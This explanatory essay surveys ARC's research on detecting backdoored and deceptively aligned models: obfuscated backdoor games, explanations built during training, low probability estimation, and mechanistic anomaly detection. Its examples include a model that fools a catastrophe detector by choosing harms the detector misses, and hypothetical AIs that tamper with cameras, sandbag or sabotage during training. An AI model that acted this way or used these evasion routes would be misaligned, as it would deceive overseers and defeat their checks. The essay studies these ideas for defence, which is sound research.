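Cryptographers have a general method for hiding a program's workings, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing its output on any input. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs but compute them in different ways, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. A neural network is also a program, so somebody could scramble one this way. In its 2026 overview, ARC accepts that analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case.

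Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out what a safety check could still detect. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on rare inputs called triggers. Deceptive alignment is similar, because a deceptive model behaves well except on inputs that suggest it is no longer in training. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a certain kind of model so that no efficient test can tell it from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. So Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input when the model receives it. They described the task as a game:

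1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to decide which.

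The defender has a chance of winning only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one clean, and the defender would have to guess.

### When a defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

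The defender can win by learning the function again. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) examples of the given function's answers, few enough that there is at least an 80 per cent chance that f and f* agree on all of them. The defender then trains a new function on these examples and uses it to predict what f would answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new examples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote differs from the given function's answer. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the defender loses at most about 15 games in a million.

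A deceptive model would probably satisfy the condition on ε, because training would correct it if it misbehaved more often. But ARC doubts that the strategy would work on such a model. Its main worry, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, is that the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning rather than on chance. Training a new model could also produce a second deceptive one. In its exact form, the strategy also takes exponential time.

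If the defender has to be efficient, the outcome depends on the class of functions.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes | The defender can learn the function again |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once | The trigger follows an unusually long path |
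| Logical circuits of moderate size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions | The attacker can obfuscate the backdoor |

The result for decision trees is the closest to what ARC wants, because the defender examines how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and gives an answer at the end of each path. Each check halves the share of inputs that stay on the path, so about one random input in a billion follows any given path of 30 checks. If the tree has 1,000 paths, the chance that a random input follows a path of 30 or more checks is less than one in a million.

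Now suppose f and f* disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that follows the trigger's path in both trees gets different answers from them. If both paths had fewer than 30 questions, they would fix fewer than 60 digits between them, and more than one input in 2⁶⁰ would follow both. So at least one path has at least 30 questions. It is almost certainly the one in f*, because the attacker chose f before the trigger was picked at random. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor just by counting the questions on the path.

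This kind of defence is easy to defeat in richer classes, even without cryptography. Thomas Read's example uses a formula that returns 1 when the last two of its n input digits are both 1. A backdoored version differs on only one input, which is all 1s followed by a final 0. In its plainest form, the backdoored formula has a part that checks whether the first n − 1 digits are all 1s, which happens so rarely that a defender could flag that part. But Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, and nothing looks unusual. A defender could expose the backdoor again by rewriting the formula, but would have to find the right way to do it.

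For circuits in general, the attacker can make detection practically impossible. Let f be an obfuscated program that uses a secret key K to give each input a one-bit answer that looks random. To make f*, the attacker replaces K with a "punctured" key, which works for every input except x* and reveals nothing about the right answer there. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for x* directly into the program and obfuscates the result. The obfuscation hides the special case, and without K both answers for x* look equally plausible, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

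Yet f* has a very short explanation, consisting of the key K, the trigger and an instruction to reverse one answer. Anyone who had K could compute the correct answer for x* and see that f* returns the other one.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. It finds a looser form of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still can't understand most of what networks compute.

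### Building the explanation during training

A developer can observe the entire training run, including the data, the random starting weights and every update. ARC hopes that this record can do for a trained network what K does for the circuit. It therefore wants to build the explanation during training, adding each piece of structure as it forms in the weights. ARC believes that a check on a model can withstand deliberate concealment only if it monitors training in this way.

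A commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet that P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. If P = NP were true in practice, a program could quickly find any short explanation that it could quickly check. ARC needs much less than that, because it only has to explain networks produced by an affordable training run, and it can observe the training.

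ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument that explaining a network should take no more compute than training it. The argument starts with the crudest kind of training, guessing parameters at random until a set of them works. If the model has 30 binary parameters, this takes up to about a billion guesses. Finding a 30-bit explanation by guessing would take about as many. The same reasoning could apply to training that improves a model in small steps, if each step requires only a correspondingly small change to the explanation.

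This argument applies only if the explanation is no longer than the model, which isn't always true. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation between distant parts of the grid might exist only because of one travelling pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation would be longer than the rule. ARC answered that a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance while the simulation runs. A search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does should therefore find the pattern too. ARC called it plausible that this limit on computation holds in general, but had no proof.

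A search also needs a way to tell which of two explanations is better. ARC assumed in its early argument that a formal definition of "explanation" would provide a way to do this, but it does not yet have such a definition for trained networks.

### "Train and explain"

ARC turned this hope into a second version of the matching sampling principle in 2025. Let s stand for all the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A training program T turns s into parameters θ = T(s), and an explaining program A turns the same s into an explanation π = A(s). The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and that every T has a matching A, such that:

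- A takes at most a constant times as long as T;
- G_M is mechanistic and takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- E_{s,c}[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{s,c}[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The third condition is the same accuracy requirement as before, except that it now averages over training runs as well as contexts. A has access to s, so it can follow everything T does.

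If A takes exactly as long as T, running it doubles the developer's training cost. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 per cent and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. But the principle doesn't limit the size of the constant, so it would still hold if A took a thousand times as long as T. It also implies only that a suitable explaining program exists for every training program, not that anyone knows how to write it. And because the accuracy is an average over training runs, the estimate for a single run could be badly wrong.

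Suppose T generates 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If these averages follow a bell curve, the winner's will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The selection may leave no trace in the finished weights, so an estimator that treated them as ordinary random weights would underestimate the average output. Because A observes the selection, it can record it in π, and G_M can raise its estimate accordingly.

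G_M must use this advice without checking it, since there is no short way to prove that a network is the luckiest of 1,000. ARC accepts this because A is the developer's own program and the principle already guarantees accuracy on average. In a version where G_M could check its advice, its time limit would be multiplied by the number of parameters, which is in the trillions for the largest models. ARC does not expect that much computation to be practical.

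The scheme also has to run from the start of training. Companies often train a base model once and adapt it many times. Matolcsi recalls that ARC thought this could be fatal to its plans, because a company that adopted the method later might have to train a new base model from scratch. Most training consists of predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. During that stage, A would have to explain why the model predicts well, in enough detail to account for whatever the company later teaches the model to do.

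ARC thinks it can meet the requirement for the networks it studied in 2025 in which only one layer of weights is trained. Ordinary training changes every layer, and ARC has no program for explaining networks trained that way. People found the explanations for the smallest AlgZoo networks by hand after training had finished.

### An explanation as a compressed history

ARC's best guess is that A would write down a kind of compression, based on two measures of how complicated a string of digits is. One measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A million random binary digits have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. But the digits have no structure, so "a million random digits" describes everything important about them.

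A string's sophistication measures only its structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set of strings in which the given string would be a typical member. For example, a string of a million digits in which every second digit copies the one before, and the others are random, has a complexity of about 500,000 bits. Its sophistication is tiny, because one sentence describes the set of all such strings. An estimator given this sentence could treat the string as a random member of the set. ARC hopes to do the same with trained networks, by treating a specially constructed network as a typical one of a known kind, so that its methods for random networks might apply.

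Both measures ignore computing time, but ARC has to account for it. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are therefore enough to reproduce all its weights. This description is very short, but using it requires repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that the explanation might also include a longer program that reproduces the network faster, then one that is longer and faster still, and so on.

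This idea connects the two halves of the plan. A training run is a process that produces the weights, so a program that monitors the run starts with one valid description and only has to find faster ones. ARC says that it does not fully understand this connection, and that it is unclear whether an explaining program would have time to find the right compression while the model trains. In the same overview, ARC describes many of these thoughts as half-baked.

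### Running out of budget

Matolcsi doubted that the search for an explanation would prioritise the right parts of the model's behaviour. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to give the search a fixed percentage of the model's training compute. The search would start with whatever most easily improved a score for the explanation's quality, but it would have to explain every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception before the compute ran out.

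The earlier example of falling apples and the orbiting Moon shows how this could go wrong. A natural score would reward the search when it derives both facts from gravity, so the search might use all its resources on physics that the model never learned and never reach the part where the model plans to deceive. Matolcsi expected many similar distractions in the model's own workings, because there are many facts, for example about human psychology, that someone could explain with enough work but whose explanation the model hasn't learned.

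One remedy would be to explain only what the model knows. Matolcsi worried that this relies too much on treating the model as a person. It makes little sense, for example, to ask what a tiny network knows when all it does is find the second-largest number in a list. Another remedy would be to start from a catastrophe detector and trace its output back to the parts of the model that matter for that output, but ARC had no method for this.

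A reader replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, but reducing the model's error somehow leads to sensible choices. The reader suggested that the right score might guide the search for explanations equally well. Matolcsi answered that training keeps whatever improves performance, while the explanation has to include scheming even when scheming makes no difference to performance, without wasting effort on everything else that makes no difference.

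### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to divide its effort in this way. ARC now imagines a family of estimators instead of a single one, written G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed for estimating X and π is the explanation. A random network needs no explanation, so π is empty. A trained network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, which describes all the structure it has learned. That explanation should be enough for typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of advice.

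The network's behaviour also has many unstructured details. These don't go into π, because the estimator can work out more of them as m grows. For the earlier circuit with 100 inputs, π would include the fact that only the first 10 matter, and the estimator would run all 1,024 combinations of those inputs itself.

This does answer part of the objection. If π describes the network rather than a list of behaviours, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. The search has to describe how the network stores and uses the two facts about apples and the Moon, but it doesn't have to discover gravity, because the reason both facts are true lies outside the network. A complete explanation would also include any machinery for deception, since that would be part of the network's learned structure.

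But the reply only works if the explanation is complete, or nearly so. A search that builds a trillion numbers will still find some parts before others, and some may be much harder to find. If it stops early or settles on an explanation that is almost right, the missing part could be the deception. The accuracy condition gives little protection against this because it averages over contexts. A behaviour that appears in one context in a billion contributes almost nothing to the average error, so an explanation could omit it and still be accurate on average. Matolcsi's remark about scheming that doesn't affect performance also applies here.

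So Christiano has replaced the question of how to allocate a limited budget with the claim that a full explanation fits within the budget. This claim is clearer, and researchers could test it on small networks without first solving the allocation problem, but it isn't yet better supported. Christiano also agrees that ARC must still choose which facts about the real world to learn from data.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to respond in detail.

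### What are the odds?

Christiano thinks ARC will very likely win its bet that good explanations exist. *Returning to ARC* also describes a "much riskier" bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and Christiano puts its chances below 50 per cent.

A test for prime numbers illustrates the riskier bet. If n is an odd prime, then dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Very few other numbers pass this test, and the smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31. A program that tried short formulas on a list of known primes could discover the test without producing any explanation of why it works. The test works because of a theorem of Fermat's, which has a short proof, but finding that proof might take more or less work than finding the formula. Mathematicians have found both formulas and proofs of this kind by hand, often with comparable effort, and Christiano takes this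 as some reason for optimism. Training now finds rules far more complicated than this one. ARC needs finding the explanation to take an amount of computation comparable to training at that scale, and Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose computation grows faster than that of training.

Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals a much lower chance, about 10 per cent, partly because that estimate includes a deadline and several further steps. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano still considers the work worthwhile, and in the same post estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and expects ARC's work over the next few years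 to reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 to 19.6 per cent.

Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and left ARC for that reason. People at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent at the time. Matolcsi compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. Matolcsi admitted that the estimate might sound overconfident, and thought there was a decent chance that the work would produce some useful technique.

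None of these figures comes from a calculation, and the people who gave them have first-hand knowledge of the project. Matolcsi's estimate also dates from before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle. The later results on random networks are progress, but those networks need no explanation, so the results are little evidence of how much compute it would take to find one.

An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish a model that keeps people safe from one that tampers with the cameras so that people look safe. ARC pointed out that if no efficient method can find such an explanation, it may also be infeasible to train a detector that tells the two models apart, even with perfectly labelled examples. ARC had neither a proof that this is always feasible nor a convincing counterexample. It expected that even a failed search would produce some useful results, such as methods that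 work on some models and a precise goal for interpretability researchers.

Christiano wrote in the summer of 2026 that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027. Matolcsi had already said that a single method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be persuasive. As of November 2026, ARC had not published such a method on its research blog, where the newest entry was still the overview from the spring.

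## What could be done with an explanation nobody can read?

If ARC could find an explanation of a large model, software could use it in two ways. In low probability estimation, the software would estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate. In mechanistic anomaly detection, it would check individual cases and flag any where the outcome looked good but came about for an unusual reason.

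### Training against a failure that never happens

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates low probability estimation with an AI engineering assistant, M. Given a description of a project, M suggests an action, which must never be one that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause such harm and 0 otherwise. ARC assumes that C is too expensive to check everything M suggests once M is in use. In an emergency, blocking M's suggestion could also be disastrous if there were no safe alternative. But developers can still use C during training:

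1. Software joins M and C into one larger network, which takes a project description and returns 1 or 0.
2. A red team, whose job is to make the model fail, chooses a distribution of project descriptions that might lead M to cause harm.
3. The estimator uses the explanation to calculate the probability that the joined network returns 1 on this distribution.
4. The developers adjust M's parameters to lower the estimate.
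5. The red team looks for another distribution with a high estimate, and the process repeats until it can't find one.

In the usual method, adversarial training, the red team has to find individual inputs on which M fails, and the developers train M to respond to them differently. If the red team finds none, the developers have nothing to train on.

Suppose that C returns 1 when some internal quantity is more than 4.5 standard deviations above its average. If the quantity follows a bell curve, this again happens about 3.4 times in a million. A batch of 1,000 examples will almost certainly contain no failure, so C always returns 0 and training has no error to correct. The estimator, however, can calculate how changing any of M's parameters would change the probability. If the developers moved the threshold to 5 standard deviations, the probability would fall to 0.29 in a million, and they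 could make this change without ever seeing a failure. So far ARC has trained a network against a calculated estimate only in its small distillation test, which did not involve rare events.

This method might expose a deceptively aligned model, because even a very good deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If it misread the date once in a trillion test inputs, testers would almost certainly miss the mistake. But its probability of catastrophe would still be much higher than that of a harmless model, which has no mechanism for deliberately choosing a catastrophic action. ARC therefore doesn't need a precise estimate, as long as the method detects that the model would deliberately cause harm under some conditions.

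Even a rough estimate can be badly wrong if the estimator ignores how the parts of a network are related. ARC describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), then computes it again and returns 1 if the two results agree. The network always returns 1, but an estimator that models one layer at a time and can't simplify h would treat the two results as independent coin tosses and estimate the average output as 1/2. ARC concluded that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

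### Fooling the detector

In practice, C would probably be a weaker AI system that the developers trust. ARC would give C more time than M gets and let it question M about each part of an action and run its own experiments. C could also treat anything it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

M might still fool C. If C recognises only one catastrophe in a thousand, the estimate will be about a thousand times too low, but a deceptive model will still look worse than a harmless one. But if M can identify a kind of catastrophe that C never recognises, a deceptive M could restrict itself to that kind and look harmless. Training could encourage this, since switching to catastrophes C can't recognise would lower the estimate. The estimate also won't distinguish deceptive models from harmless ones if C mistakes harmless actions for catastrophes more often than a deceptive model slips up.

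ARC replies that it is more likely to fail at finding a good estimation method than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe, so it has not prioritized better detectors. It also hopes to strengthen C with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because M chose it to look that way. Estimation would then depend on anomaly detection, which is less developed.

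### Too small to train on

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) discusses bad behavior that even a perfect detector would miss in testing, because testers can't produce the input that triggers it. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a red team that doesn't know them can't put them in a test. The team could try random primes of about the right size, but each would have less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being a factor.

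A perfect estimator would report a probability of catastrophe about that small. Training responds mainly to whatever changes the estimate most, so larger risks and small errors elsewhere would outweigh this risk, and the model would keep its plan. Matolcsi also worries that training might lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes instead of making the model safer.

ARC accepts that the RSA-2048 example defeats the simple version of the method, but hopes that a better estimator would understand the future inputs at least as well as the model does. If the model has learned that somebody will probably factorise RSA-2048 one day, the estimate should reflect that. ARC's 2026 overview suggests that building the explanation during training would let the estimator follow even a plan that relies on science no human knows. But Matolcsi points out that finding the probability a scheming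 model assigns to its own signal means extracting a belief the model has reason to hide. Tracking distributions through a network doesn't obviously help with that.

Ordinary misbehaviour raises a different difficulty. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. As in the earlier example with three conditions, multiplying the separate probabilities gives far too low an estimate if the properties tend to occur together. But here the correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, and the model may contain no information about it.

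ARC answers that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own information. Matolcsi considers this reasonable for detecting a scheme, but doubts that it will help developers predict everyday failures, since a model would rarely have information about how often prompts will cause it to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, proposes a way to measure another everyday risk, which arises because language models choose their words partly at random. A prompt that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one, which matters when users send billions of queries a day.

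### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not output. ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any proposed action, and the owner wants to choose an action that keeps the diamond safe. Locking the door would make the cameras show the diamond in place, but so would letting a robber take it and feeding the cameras a false picture. The predicted pictures are the same for both actions, but the model's internal calculations may distinguish the two outcomes.

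ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes the following procedure:

1. Collect examples in which the diamond appears safe and nobody has tampered with the cameras.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in these examples.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond after some new action, test whether π accounts for this prediction too.
4. If it doesn't, treat the action as possible tampering.

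π has to explain a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the cameras agree about where it is, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. If the model simulates physics in detail, π might trace this pattern to a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras.

Now suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber made the fake to match. The original arrangement of atoms was not stable, so π does not apply. The software only has to check whether the steps in π occurred, so it can detect this without anyone knowing which numbers in the network represent atoms or diamonds.

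This method looks for cases where the model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary. Standard anomaly detection instead looks for unusual inputs, though the model might process those normally.

A real model would predict a safe-looking diamond for many reasons, and nobody would have labelled them as good or bad. The explanation might even include tampering, if the model gives it a small probability in the training examples. ARC's solution is to flag a new case if any combination of reasons that accounts for enough of the training cases fails to explain it. Suppose three separate reasons account for 90, 9.99 and 0.01 per cent of the safe-looking cases in training, and the developers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1 per cent. The software then considers every combination that covers at least 99.9 per cent of the cases. The first two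 reasons are enough on their own, so the software flags a new case that depends on the third. It accepts a case that depends on the second, because every combination that covers enough cases includes that reason.

The software will also flag harmless reasons if they are rare enough. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because developers could reduce them by preparing cleaner examples and lowering the 0.1 per cent limit.

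ARC hopes to use the same method against deceptive alignment. It imagines a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In training, the model concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. Once in use, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers now vary with its strategy. If the software detects the difference, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough if the shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can work out what the model should have done.

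### False alarms from good ideas

A method that flags new mechanisms will also flag good ideas that work in new ways. Suppose the training examples contain no robberies, and the model later proposes a trap that stops a robber. The diamond is then safe for a reason that never occurred in training. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down.

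Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill, but others at ARC thought only something stranger would cause them. They couldn't settle the question because no algorithm existed.

ARC suggested two responses in 2022. For deceptive alignment, it might be enough to refer unusual cases for closer inspection. That isn't enough for the vault, where the AI must be able to use new defences, so ARC proposed adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the trap stops the robber, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is still there, whereas if the robber tampers with them, each gives a good reading because of what the robber did to it.

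The software would therefore look for the last common cause of the two readings. In the training examples, that is the diamond's presence in the vault. A new defence changes how the diamond is kept safe but nothing that happens afterwards, whereas tampering produces the readings independently of the diamond. The robber's plan is also a common cause, but it isn't needed to explain why the readings agree in training. ARC thought this approach might work for simple explanations, such as those in cumulant propagation, but put it aside until it knew what form explanations would take in general.

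### Half-finished tampering

ARC later proposed detecting tampering through the inconsistent evidence it tends to leave when half-finished. If someone deletes half the steps from an honest plan, the door may stay unlocked and the diamond may disappear, but every camera will show the same empty vault. If they delete half the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Software could therefore delete different parts of a proposed action and use the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show each time. Disagreement between the cameras would suggest tampering.

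The proposal has a serious flaw if the robber also tampers with the cameras. An honest AI would protect every camera, but if the software deleted half of this protection, the robber would succeed in tampering with the unprotected cameras. Their pictures would then be inconsistent with those from the other cameras, and the software would flag an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no solution.

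The method may also fail if the AI delegates by hiring people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting part of the hiring process will probably make the whole scheme either succeed or fail, so there would be no inconsistency. ARC proposed deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that one of the people will deal with the first camera, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest plan also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and it isn't clear what the cameras would show if the software deleted that fact.

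A plan with 100 steps also has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, which is too many to try. Matolcsi was less worried about this problem and expected that an efficient search could solve it.

The proposal also has little to do with heuristic explanations. Researchers can already delete parts of an input or add noise to a network's internal values and see whether signs of deception appear. Matolcsi calls such experiments very promising, but does not see why the experiments would need a heuristic explanation.

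### The usual reason

A deceptively aligned model always does whatever it expects to help it gain power in the long run, so it would turn on people for the same reason it behaved well in training. Matolcsi therefore doubts that the betrayal would count as an anomaly. A definition of the "usual reason" broad enough to cover new kinds of drill may also cover the betrayal, but a narrow definition would cause constant false alarms. The model may also have carried out small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, which would make the betrayal look even less unusual.

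One possible answer, from ARC's paperclip example, is that honest and strategic responses vary for different reasons even when both serve the same aim. But ARC has not shown that any definition catches the betrayal without also flagging too many harmless cases.

To avoid arguing about definitions, ARC often studied an easier problem called safe distillation. A trusted model T gives good answers but is very slow. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from T's. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time U takes, without running T.

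Matolcsi thinks even this may be infeasible. Suppose T plays chess by examining every possible continuation, while U is a neural network that chooses a move quickly. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which parts of U correspond to which parts of T's search. Without such a correspondence, the software has no obvious way to detect when U deliberately plays badly.

Two mechanisms might even be clearly different and still impossible to tell apart quickly. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) illustrates this with a stricter version of the earlier test for prime numbers. A number n passes if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. The smallest composite number that passes is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all happen to divide 560.

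Suppose someone who knew only this test asked a computer for a large prime with some additional property. If the property were rare among primes but common among other numbers, the computer might return a number like 561, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions after which the diamond looks safe might find ones that tamper with the cameras, and the predictor might contain nothing that distinguished tampering from keeping the diamond safe.

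Mathematicians have since found better tests for prime numbers, so primes are not a real counterexample, and ARC knew of no clear case in which every efficient test fails. But ARC saw no obvious way for a program to get from the simple test to a better one automatically. Christiano guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that software can always distinguish different mechanisms well enough to rule out tampering.

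If it can't, even a full human understanding of the model wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no efficient way to recognise tampering. ARC's fallback would be to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the job properly. ARC finds this prospect frightening, since the most capable AI systems would still tamper if they could.

### Experiments on "quirky" models

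Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler kinds of anomaly detection on real language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, represented by "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another group, represented by "Bob". The rule sometimes gave the right answer, so the answer alone did not always reveal which method the model had used.

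The team built detectors from easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other Alice names and twelve Bob names. A detector therefore had to recognise the faulty method even though the normal cases also had new names and harder questions. One type of detector recorded the network's internal values on the easy questions and measured how far a new question's values lay from the usual range. Others compared each question with its nearest neighbours, or estimated how much different parts of the network affected the answer.

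The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best average scores across tasks were 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also study the test questions, without knowing which were which, reached 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between tasks, as these averages over all the detectors show:

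| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so a failure of training alone doesn't explain the low scores for sentiment. No detector worked well on every task for both models.

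Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well when both methods gave the same answer as when the answers differed. For example, the distance-based detector scored 0.83 for Mistral when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection has to work when the answers match, because tampering also produces a normal-looking result by an abnormal route. But the detectors may have responded partly to the names. They usually scored higher in an earlier version of the task with fewer names.

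Even a score of 0.85 would be too low to guard against rare catastrophes. If the anomaly scores of normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of the abnormal cases also flags about 43 per cent of the normal ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

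These detectors learned what was statistically normal from a sample and flagged departures from it. None of them used a heuristic explanation or checked why the model gave its answer. The experiments therefore show what simple statistics can do on artificial tasks, but provide little evidence about ARC's proposal.

### On the back burner

ARC treats anomaly detection as an optional addition to low probability estimation. According to its 2026 overview, ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. The overview says a working anomaly detection method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher who wrote the overview could not begin to describe how the method would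 work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many colleagues remained optimistic.

Matolcsi, whose criticisms ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, did not expect either method to solve alignment in the worst case. But Matolcsi had more hope for anomaly detection, which might at least produce techniques developers could use alongside other safety methods.

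## Can machine checking take the place of human understanding?

Machine checking can replace human understanding of a mathematical proof, as long as people understand what the proof is supposed to show and have good reason to trust the checker. A heuristic explanation has no comparable check. The estimator uses the explanation without verifying it, and the estimate applies only to the question that somebody posed.

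### Proofs that nobody reads

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one pattern from a fixed list. For every pattern on the list, they used a computer to show that four colours would be enough for the whole map if they were enough for all smaller maps. The smallest map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five. The list had more than a thousand patterns, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

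In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed the meaning of "proof". As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Tymoczko thought a traditional proof convinces people, can be written in a formal language, and can be surveyed by a person. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believe it because they trust the machine, much as scientists trust their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem partly from experience, and that mathematics is open to the same kinds of error as an experiment.

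Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true of a computer's. Detlefsen and Luker argued that long calculations by hand also rely on experience, so the computer introduced nothing new. Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem partly from experience, but thought a computer's report could deserve more trust than a mathematician's. The theorem's history supports Prawitz, since an incorrect proof from 1879 stood for ten years before anyone found the mistake.

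A serious worry remained that the programmer had made a mistake, which running the program again would not reveal. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier describes how to address this with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The largest patterns in a later version of the proof each involve about 20 million cases. Instead of writing out these cases, Gonthier formally proved once that any pattern a certain program approves has the required property. The checker then runs that program on each pattern.

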